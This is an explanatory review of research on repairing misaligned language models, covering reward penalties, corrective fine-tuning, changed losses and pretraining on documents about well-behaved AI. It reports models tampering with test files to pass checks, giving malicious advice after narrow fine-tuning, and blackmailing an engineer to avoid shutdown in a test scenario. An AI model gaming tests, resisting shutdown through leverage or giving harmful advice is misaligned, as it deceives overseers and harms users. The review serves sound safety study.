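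The researchers then tried several repairs on Qwen2.5-7B. One was to penalize cheating in the reward. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer that failed the test earned 0, and a cheat that passed earned 1 − p, where p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Under every penalty, a successful cheat still earned more than an honest failure but less than a correct answer. Every penalty brought cheating below 20%, larger penalties reduced it more, and the model kept improving at the real task.

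Removing all the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems correctly, the best result of any repair. Telling the model during reinforcement learning not to tamper with the test also stopped most cheating, but it made the model worse at solving problems, and with the stricter wording the model solved none correctly.

Khalifa and colleagues agree with Baldo and colleagues that penalties in the reward can reduce hacking without sacrificing quality. Changing the data, however, gave the best repair in one experiment and failed in the other. One likely reason is that removing the bad examples left nothing for good ones to outweigh, while the counselling reward model was still trained on all its original pairs. The arithmetic task also had a single known loophole, whereas a counsellor's reply can score highly for the wrong reasons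 in many ways.

Filtering also left the loophole open, because the model could still edit the test file and earn reward for cheating. It only kept the model from seeing examples of how to cheat, which is enough only if the model doesn't discover the trick by itself. Of the eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat without any such examples, so filtering could not have helped them. A developer who expects a policy to explore widely would be safer using the penalty as well. The penalty also reduced cheating on tasks outside the training. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, cheating fell from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

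To filter the data, a developer has to check every example accurately, but only once, whereas the penalty requires a program that checks every answer for tampering during training. Tampering is easy to detect when cheating always means editing a file. Bad counselling replies have no comparable sign, so both the penalties and the new pairs in that experiment depended on which replies a language model rated as bad.

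## Misaligned language models repaired by further fine-tuning

In Countdown-Code, examples of cheating at arithmetic also led a model to cheat on ordinary programming problems. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) described a wider effect in *Emergent Misalignment*, where a model that had learned to write insecure code then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples. A developer who discovers such behaviour can add a counterweight by training the model further on good examples, or change the loss or reward used in training.

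### How bad code leads to bad advice

The training set paired 6,000 requests for Python code each with an answer containing a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, a summary of the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports that the retrained GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model, and one of these answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity.

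To measure the effect, researchers usually ask a model the same open questions many times, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Studies use different questions and judges, so their rates of misaligned answers are only roughly comparable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a low overall rate can conceal a large shift in one kind of behaviour.

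Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields other than code, including health, law, maths and car maintenance. Each set of answers made the model broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers in the same fields did not cause misalignment.

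Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also proposed an explanation. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate the many kinds of people who wrote or appear in its training text. A villain or a sarcastic joker is more likely to give bad advice than a helpful assistant is, so fine-tuning can lower the loss on bad advice by making the model act more like such a character. The character then behaves badly on other subjects too. The researchers found an internal feature of GPT-4o that responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it in misaligned models reduced their bad behaviour.

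The training procedure works as intended here. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that, in most cases, models became more misaligned outside the narrow training data as their loss on that data fell.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the original result with GPT-4o, but fine-tuning on insecure code consistently misaligned only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Bad advice affects small models more strongly than insecure code does, so many experiments on repairs use bad advice instead.

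### Adding good examples afterwards

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on correct answers. After 35 steps of four examples each, training on secure code had reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, which came from a single borderline answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%.

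This repair is a counterweight because it kept the same loss function. The bad examples were no longer in the training data, so nothing in the loss rewarded the model for keeping its bad behaviour. In a mixture, the good examples would have had to outweigh the bad ones.

The two percentages make the repair look more complete than it was. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from another field mainly suppresses the spread of bad behaviour, while good data from the same field does more to reverse the original training.

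Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared different kinds of good data used to repair a misaligned model. Epifano first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on 6,849 bad medical answers and an equal number of ordinary chat conversations. This raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 0.5% to 28.5%. Each repair then fine-tuned the resulting model for 107 steps on 1,712 good examples. The quality column shows ratings of the model's answers to medical questions it had not seen in training. The first two quality scores are calculated from differences that Epifano reports.

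| Further training | Misaligned answers | Quality of medical answers (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | 73 |
| Corrected answers to the original questions | 2.4% | 75 |

None of the repairs fully restored quality to the original model's score of 85.5. Misalignment differed by 12.5 percentage points between corrected answers and ordinary chat (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 19.2).

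Training on ordinary chat did surprisingly little, given that health advice had almost realigned a model trained on insecure code. This is probably because half of Epifano's first training set was ordinary chat from the same source, so the model had already learned to chat normally while misbehaving elsewhere. Correct answers to new medical questions worked about as well as corrected answers to the original questions. A developer may therefore need to know only the subject of the bad examples and not have to find each one.

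Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that such repairs are as quick and lasting as they look. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice did not misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. They conclude that the apparently rapid realignment was largely an effect of answer length.

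Their finding is a good reason to distrust any experiment in which good and bad answers differ in form, but it does not explain Epifano's results. Epifano told the language model that wrote the corrections to stay within 25% of the original length, and chose chat answers of similar length to the corrections. The finding that a repaired model can relapse is harder to dismiss, because Epifano did not train the repaired models any further.

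### Correcting or deleting bad examples

A developer who finds bad examples before training can delete or correct them. Epifano selected some of the bad medical answers at random, either removed them or replaced each with a correct answer to the same question, and then trained a fresh copy of the model on the edited data. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over three training runs. With no editing, it was 28.5%.

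| Bad examples selected | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4 | 24.8 |
| 25% | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 26.3 | 14.1 |

The difference at 10% could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. The confidence interval for the advantage of correcting a quarter of the examples is wide, from 1.5 to 13.2 points.

The overall share of bad examples does not explain these results. Deleting half of the bad answers left 3,424 among 10,273 examples (33%). Correcting a quarter left 5,137 among 13,698 (37.5%), yet the model trained on the corrected data behaved better. The two datasets differ in their medical questions. Correction gave a quarter of these questions good answers, whereas deletion left only those with bad answers, so a model trained after deletion could fit its data by answering all medical questions badly.

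Epifano ran several variations to find out what makes correction work:

- Deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding correct answers to the same number of new medical questions gave 23.1%, about halfway between deletion and correction.
- Rewording a tenth of the bad answers while keeping their bad advice gave 29.6%, so new wording alone did not help.
- Correcting the quarter that a language model judged most harmful lowered the rate by a further 3.5 points compared with correcting a random quarter. The gain was smaller on a second model and absent with financial advice.
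- Leaving all the bad examples in place and adding 1,712 careful answers about subjects such as home repairs, bicycles and pets gave 22.7%.

The last of these is a pure counterweight, and it did more than deleting half of the bad examples. But it did not noticeably improve the model's medical answers, while correcting a quarter of the examples raised the quality of those answers by 17.3 points.

Correction also beat deletion by 5.1 points on the second model, Gemma 4, and by 14.9 points with risky financial advice. Epifano also trained a model on examples of reward hacking and scored its behaviour on new tasks from 0 (honest) to 100. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples left the score at about 63, but replacing them with honest answers lowered it to about 42.

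In Countdown-Code, by contrast, removing bad examples was the best repair, but the researchers removed every cheating example, while Epifano never removed more than half. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when a quarter of its health examples were wrong, or when three-quarters of its code examples were insecure. Deleting bad examples may therefore work well for a developer who can find nearly all of them, but one who can find only some would probably do better to correct those.

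Even a small share of bad examples left in the training data may matter. Wang and colleagues found that the feature linked to bad characters became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still passed the standard test.

### What the repair leaves behind

A model can pass the standard test because its bad behaviour is gone or because the questions don't bring it out. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good chat answers. Less than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when a system prompt required answers to the same questions in a code-like format, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. For GPT-4.1, a later model, the figure was 31.2%.

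Part of this result is predictable from the training mixture, since a model that can tell code from chat fits the data best by writing bad code, however much good chat the mixture contains. For GPT-4o, raising insecure code from 20% to 90% of the mixture cut the ratio of good examples to bad ones by a factor of 36, but the share of misaligned answers to code-like prompts rose only from 22.3% to 25.0%. For GPT-4.1, that share rose more, to 43.3%.

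The bad examples contained only insecure code, but a code-like format also brings out harmful answers to questions about money or boredom. The arithmetic does not explain this. It is emergent misalignment again, now confined to prompts that resemble the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues call it conditional misalignment.

The subject of a prompt can have the same effect as its format. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes: 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when three of those questions mentioned the sea, fishing or seafood, 1.4% to 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

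#### Good examples added after the bad ones

In a separate experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 good chat answers. This repair worked much better, but 0.41% of the answers under the code-like format were still misaligned, roughly ten times the rate on the standard questions. These misaligned answers came mostly from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under this format.

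The order of training probably accounts for much of the difference between 22.3% and 0.41%. The mixture included insecure code throughout training, so the loss kept reinforcing bad behaviour on code-like prompts. In the later experiment, the model was trained on chat answers after the insecure code, so they could gradually weaken what it had learned from the code. Few of the chat answers are likely to have resembled the insecure code, though, so they corrected the model's behaviour on code-like prompts only indirectly.

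A rate of 0.41% is low, but it would still mean about 4,100 bad answers per million prompts of this kind, and a developer who tested only ordinary questions would miss them. The result supports Wang and colleagues' advice to check the examples near the end of training most carefully.

#### Good examples that share the context

If conditional misalignment arises because the model sees only bad answers in a certain context, good answers in that context should reduce it. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested this on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice, mixed with 1,080 good answers to general requests. On standard questions unrelated to the bad advice, between 1.9% and 5.6% of the model's answers were misaligned. The rates were far higher when the user mentioned a situation from the field of the bad advice before asking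 one of the same questions.

The researchers then replaced half of the good examples with copies of the other half. In one version, they added a sentence about the user's situation, taken from the prompts in the bad training set, to the start or end of each copy and left the answers unchanged. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers when the test prompt mentioned such a situation.

| Good examples mixed in | Security | Legal | Medical |
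|---|---|---|---|
| General requests only | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half are plain copies | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| Half are copies with an everyday situation | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Half are copies with a situation from the bad examples | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

The number of good examples was the same in every row, so the added sentences caused the improvement. Even sentences describing everyday situations produced about three-quarters of it. The model had apparently learned to misbehave in response to both the subject of a prompt and its form, in which a user describes a situation before asking for something.

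This counterweight confines the bad behaviour but does not remove it. When users asked for advice in the field of the bad examples, more than 90% of the answers were still misaligned. Mai and Kaczér intended this, because their method is for companies that let customers fine-tune a model and do not know what is in the customers' data. They tested only one small model, and their copies offer no protection in contexts that the added sentences do not cover.

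Their result suggests that Epifano's corrections would leave less conditional misalignment than ordinary chat does, because the corrections pair medical questions with good answers. But Epifano did not test the repaired models on prompts resembling the bad examples, so the reduction to 2.4% may not hold on such prompts.

Training on good examples can itself cause misalignment if the model applies them in the wrong context. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that several models trained on answers that were appropriate in their original context then gave the same kind of answer where it was inappropriate. On tests about gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. A developer would not notice this problem by checking each example separately.

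#### Instructions that explain the bad behaviour away

Dubiński and colleagues also tested a repair called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the bad training examples, such as telling the model that it is malicious, so that the bad behaviour looks expected. The model can then learn to misbehave when it receives this instruction, and training is less likely to change its usual character.

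The method reduced or eliminated misalignment when the instruction was absent. But the instruction brought the misbehaviour back, and so did some harmless system prompts with a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers helped in one test with GPT-4.1. When the researchers repeated the training instruction, 11.6% of that model's answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% for a version trained on another model's answers.

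*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several of these studies and notes that the repairs also reduced misbehaviour on the triggering prompts. The repairs are worth using, as long as the developer does not treat a clean result on the standard questions as proof that the problem is gone.

### Changing the loss

A developer can also change what fine-tuning minimizes. Adjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, does not seem to be enough. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules, and none gave noticeably better behaviour at a similar loss.

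Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared changing the loss with adding good examples. Like Mai and Kaczér, they studied defences for companies that let customers fine-tune a model. Such a company would have to apply its defence to every customer's training, so the defence must not stop harmless customers from teaching the model something new.

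Their changed loss adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

loss = ordinary loss + 0.1 × divergence from the original model.

The divergence measures how much the model's probabilities for the next token differ from those of the original. It starts at zero and grows as the model changes. The researchers calculated it on the customer's training examples.

The counterweight consisted of good answers to general requests, equal to 5% of the customer's data. In one version, the researchers chose these at random. In another, they chose examples that misaligned models predicted much less accurately than an aligned model did, since a model becoming misaligned would incur a high loss on them. Refusals ranked high by this measure but made the trained model less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out.

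They tested these defences on Qwen2.5-7B with bad code and with bad legal, medical and security advice. The table averages the results over the four sets. The last column shows how often the model gave bad answers in the customer's own field, which measures how well it learned from the data. A lower rate counts as a drawback in this experiment, because a defence that stops the model from learning something bad may also stop it from learning something useful.

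| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned in the customer's field |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Penalty on drift | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Good examples, random | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| Good examples, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% |

Both repairs prevented most of the broad misalignment, but the penalty also halved what the model learned in the customer's field, while the selected good examples did not reduce it. However, with the penalty only about 1% of the model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 13% with the selected good examples and 18% with no defence.

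The repairs interfered with some harmless tasks more than others. One task was algebra in which the symbols for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing had swapped meanings. On the three versions with swapped symbols, ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38%. Accuracy stayed at 0% to 1% with the penalty, but reached 29% to 38% with good examples mixed in. The penalty grows with any departure from the original model, whether harmful or wanted by the customer, and this task requires answers that contradict the model's earlier training.

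A more realistic task, answering questions about texts in Faroese (a language with about 70,000 speakers), showed no such problem. The model scored 44.6% with the penalty, 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and about 40% to 41% with good examples. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller model school mathematics, the penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%, while accuracy with good examples was 91.3%. Kaczér and colleagues say it is an open question how much the penalty would hurt real customers. Apart from the mathematics, these results come from single training runs, so small differences mean little.

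The choice of penalty also matters. A second penalty, based on the distance between the two models' internal activations, left broad misalignment at 18.8%. Another defence artificially strengthened an "evil" feature inside the model during training, without changing the loss or the data, so that training would shift the model's own parameters less in that direction. Broad misalignment fell to an average of 0.8%, but at the same strength, accuracy in the mathematics test dropped to 38.3%, compared with 66.3% before any training.

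On these figures, selected good examples are the best defence, and Kaczér and colleagues recommend them. But they did not test prompts that resembled the customer's data. Mai and Kaczér later did, and found misaligned shares of up to 58.2% with general good examples. The penalty might do better on such prompts because it holds the model close to the original on the customer's examples, which is presumably why the model learned less of the bad advice. Mai and Kaczér did not compare their copies with a changed loss, so it remains unclear which repair leaves less conditional misalignment.

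### Changing the reward after the damage

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, compared the two repairs on models that were already misaligned, then tried to bring the bad behaviour back. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They then tried three repairs, each with the same number of prompts and training updates.

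The first was fine-tuning on good answers from a set of 500 examples. The second replaced most of this with reinforcement learning, using a language model's rating of each answer's alignment as the reward. The third, which He and colleagues call PEARL, used the same reward but also gave the model the openings of bad answers that the misaligned model had written. The model had to continue them, and the reward depended only on the continuation. This taught it to recover from a bad start, which it would rarely encounter when writing its own answers from the beginning.

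| Repair | Misaligned after the repair | After 18,000 more examples of insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Reward | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Reward, with bad openings | 1.0% | Under 2% |

The three repairs looked similar at first, but the good examples lost much of their effect when the model was exposed to bad data again. This supports Rao and colleagues' doubts about how long such a repair lasts, and it favours changing the objective. The language model that supplied the reward also graded the test, which could inflate the scores of the two reward-based repairs, although He and colleagues also ran checks with other judges.

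Further training on harmless data did much less to undo the repair. The repaired models' misalignment hardly changed after they trained on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. A company could therefore repair a model with good examples and keep improving it, as long as the model didn't later train on similar bad data.

Changing the reward did not have an advantage in every case. He and colleagues also trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning alone failed to repair Qwen3-4B, a small model. The model still followed the hint in 74.8% of the cases tested, and its accuracy on questions without hints fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. It probably produced too few good answers for reinforcement learning to reward. A short round of fine-tuning on good examples beforehand prevented the failure.

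Training on good examples alone reduced cheating in the same model to 3.9%. This repair also held up better than PEARL when the researchers trained the repaired models on 2,000 more examples of cheating. He and colleagues attribute this to the choice of examples. Each contained a misleading hint followed by sound reasoning and the right answer, so the model practised good behaviour on the prompts that had made it cheat. No such set of prompts existed for the model trained on insecure code, because it could misbehave in response to almost any question.

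## Pretraining with added documents about well-behaved AI

The repairs in the previous section began during or after fine-tuning, but a developer can also act earlier, in pretraining. Some pretraining text is about AI, and in novels, films and safety research the AI often deceives people, seeks power or resists being switched off. When a developer later gives the model the role of an AI assistant, the model may predict that such an assistant behaves like the AIs in that text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

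Hu, Wright and colleagues provided early evidence in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained a model on documents that discussed whether Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, tends to hack its rewards. The documents contained no demonstrations of hacking, but training on them could still make the model hack its rewards more or less often.

One response is to remove text about AI from the training data. The counterweight approach keeps that text and adds documents in which AI behaves well. The model still learns with the same next-token prediction loss.

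### Four models with different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared the two approaches by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a final stage (midtraining). The baseline model got ordinary text. For the second model, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the web text. The other two got the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

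To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on publications about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it adopt the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

For 2,671 of the questions, language models wrote documents about AIs in similar situations, in forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots. Each question had about 2,800 documents of each kind. The other 1,503 questions were based on a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

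| Pretraining text | Matched questions | Unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, even though that text stayed in the data. The filter had flagged about 46 billion tokens, roughly nine times the 5 billion tokens of good examples added to the web text. By the earlier formula for mixtures, the good examples added a term with a weight of only 0.01 to the loss. But few ordinary documents describe in detail what an AI chooses in such a dilemma, so the added ones probably made up much of the text relevant to the questions.

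Combining filtering with added documents reduced misaligned choices on the matched questions to 4%. In the LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one commenter objected to filtering, arguing that a model needs to have read about things like reward hacking to understand which actions people consider bad. A model that hasn't might draw worse conclusions from being rewarded for a hack it discovers during training. The research team replied that it did not expect to recommend filtering, partly because a model ignorant of AI risks would be less useful for research and policy advice.

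### After identical post-training

Developers post-train a model before releasing it. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, fine-tuning them on 2.15 million conversations and then training them on pairs of better and worse answers. They then repeated the test with a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the matched questions, the baseline chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, the filtered model 28%, and the model with good examples 9%. On the unmatched questions, the baseline chose it 31% of the time and the model with good examples 7%.

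The researchers also trained versions that received the synthetic documents only in midtraining, roughly the last tenth of the process, or only in an extra billion tokens of training afterwards. Both versions used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, a tenth of the original amount. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the matched questions. The figures after post-training use the same system prompt.

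| When the documents were added | Good examples: before post-training | Good examples: after | Bad examples: before post-training | Bad examples: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2 | 9.3 | 50.8 | 20.9 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 | 13.8 | 67.2 | 42.3 |
| Extra training at the end | 0.9 | 9.4 | 73.5 | 42.6 |

Before post-training, documents added late had more effect on the models. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which applied a similar method to concern for animals, suggests that what a model learns last may be more salient. After post-training, good examples added at the end worked about as well as good examples added throughout. This makes the repair much more practical, because a developer can apply it to an existing model instead of training one from scratch, which cost about $35,000 even at this small size.

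The results for bad examples are harder to explain. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout pretraining was less misaligned than both the baseline and the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with plenty of exposure to bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Yet when the bad examples came late, they raised misalignment well above the baseline's 34%. The hypothesis that training on examples of bad AI makes a model misaligned therefore needs at least a qualification about timing. The researchers were able to do only one training run for each condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

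An earlier version of the study tested whether the effect persists after more training on unrelated material. According to the LessWrong post on *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and Python questions. The baseline and the model with bad examples largely returned to the misalignment rates they had before post-training. The model with good examples did not get worse, although in that version its training text had also been filtered.

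The average score on seven standard capability tests fell modestly, from 49% to 45% when good examples were present throughout and to 47% when they came late. The largest falls were from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense. But a model with both filtering and good examples still scored 66% on PIQA, so the documents may not have caused that drop.

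### What the questions test

The baseline model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This may reflect a small model's uncertainty about what an AI would do more than a tendency to misbehave. If so, the good examples may mainly have taught the model which answer people expect.

The unmatched questions rule out the possibility that the model had only memorized the right choice for each scenario in its documents. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets in the same format, and both cover risks such as deception and power-seeking, so a model that had learned to pick whichever option sounded more like the AI in the good documents would do well on both. Neither set tests what a model would do in the middle of a long task, when nobody has listed the options and it has to identify the problem itself. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were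 too weak for such tests.

Other results suggest that the benefit was fairly narrow. Training on good examples hardly changed the models' scores on a test of five broad personality traits and did not prevent emergent misalignment. The researchers also tried adding fiction, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes dilemmas. One LessWrong commenter took this as a sign that much of the main effect came from those documents' similarity to the test questions. The researchers' own explanation, which could also be right, was that stories are mostly plot and scenery and contain perhaps a twentieth as many direct descriptions of how the AI should behave.

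Ordinary training can also produce low scores on this test. OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size, chose the misaligned action on 8% of the matched questions under the same system prompt, slightly less often than the model with good examples. It was much more capable, averaging 64% on the seven standard tests. So the baseline's 34% is a poor guide to how much the added documents would help a well-trained model.

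### Changing the pretraining objective

Researchers had tried to repair pretraining before, by changing what it optimizes. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, wanted models that wrote less offensive text, leaked less personal information and followed the style rules of the programming language Python. For each goal, software scored every sentence or line of the training text. The researchers then compared standard pretraining with five alternatives, using models of 124 million parameters:

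- Filtering left out documents with poor scores.
- Conditional training put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence. The model learned to predict the marked text, and when it wrote something itself, the researchers started it with the "good" marker.
- Unlikelihood training reversed the goal for bad sentences. If p is the probability of the next token, standard training maximizes log p. For a bad sentence, this method maximized log(1 − p), multiplied by a constant, and so made the sentence less likely.
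- Two further methods gave more weight to text with better scores.

Conditional training offered the best overall trade-off between reducing bad output and preserving capability. It lowered a classifier's average estimate of the chance that a sample was toxic from 0.0141 with standard pretraining to 0.0011, and the model remained about as capable on most tests. Filtering also reduced bad output, but it reduced capability the most on two of the three tasks. Unlikelihood training worked well only against toxicity, and the two weighting methods brought little improvement.

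Without markers, a model that fits its data perfectly writes offensive sentences as often as they occur in the data. If every offensive sentence there follows a "bad" marker, the same model will write none after a "good" marker, and it can still learn vocabulary and facts from the bad text. This method changes the text and still trains the model to predict the next token, although Korbak and colleagues call it a change of objective. Their most successful method is therefore closer to a counterweight than unlikelihood training is.

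Starting early mattered more than it did for Tice and colleagues. On personal information, where lower scores are better, conditional training scored 0.0013 when used throughout, 0.0018 when started halfway, and 0.0023 when used only for the last tenth. A model trained on billions of tokens without markers has to unlearn habits that affect all its writing, whereas the documents about AI only have to change what it predicts about one character. None of the models was safe against a determined attacker, and every model's output kept getting worse over ten rounds of increasingly effective prompts.

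Nobody has compared the two repairs on the same harm. Software can score toxicity because it is a property of the sentence itself, but a document that describes a misaligned AI may be a warning, a joke or a careful analysis. Marking all such text as bad would teach the model to avoid the subject rather than to behave well.

Later work has mixed both approaches. Korbak and colleagues report that Google added markers to a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data, with good results for toxicity. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrote harmful web text to add explanations and context, which made harmful phrases rarer but did not eliminate them. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) builds on the same methods, which include rewriting text, marking potentially unsafe text, and turning the most harmful documents into conversations in which the model refuses a request.

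O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, combined a marker with added documents. They invented a token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of text explaining that AIs may misbehave when this token is present but behave normally otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model given the same prompts but not trained on the documents. Its rate of broader misalignment was 17%, compared with 41% for the other model.

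This is a large improvement, but ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no extra documents, did at least as well. The new method also gave inconsistent results on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts resembling those used in fine-tuning brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token, much as they did in the earlier experiments on conditional misalignment.

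### Tests by AI companies

Korbak later joined OpenAI and led a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a much stronger model, reported in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The team started with a model the size of the reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens showing AI behaving well and another on the same amount showing AI behaving badly, while a third copy got neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

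On the original two-option questions, the copies ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly had similar results, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may help by making the subject more salient, however the AIs in the documents behave. This would also fit Tice and colleagues' odd result that bad examples throughout pretraining left their model better behaved after post-training.

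Anthropic has had more success. In its test, a fictional AI learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives the AI an opportunity for blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. They infer that outside its trained character the model falls back on what it learned about AI in pretraining, as the hypothesis predicts.

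The team trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit persisted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. That model never resorted to blackmail or similar acts in the company's tests, but Anthropic had also improved other parts of its training, so this result can't be attributed to the documents alone.

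Example conversations may be a counterweight that requires less training text. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, and its average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios fell from 22% to about 1%. Training on ten times as many tokens of an AI simply declining to misbehave in scenarios similar to those three reduced the rate only to 15%. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour seems to help, whichever form the added text takes.

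The companies' results differ partly because they ran different experiments. Anthropic's documents described a named character and its principles, while OpenAI used scenarios about assorted AIs. A commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained* pointed out that Anthropic tested persistence only with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which pushes in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI trained its model on mathematics and code, which doesn't push in that direction, so its test was harder. Another commenter noted that Anthropic adds its documents after pretraining the base model, so its results are not evidence about adding them from the start.

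In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing Gemini's good traits. The documents improved behaviour on most of the tests, while training on example conversations improved it on all of them. The team spent weeks getting no positive results from the documents, and early attempts severely damaged the model's capabilities. The first models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

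### Whether later training outweighs the documents

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that pretraining influences a model's alignment much less than post-training does. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice.

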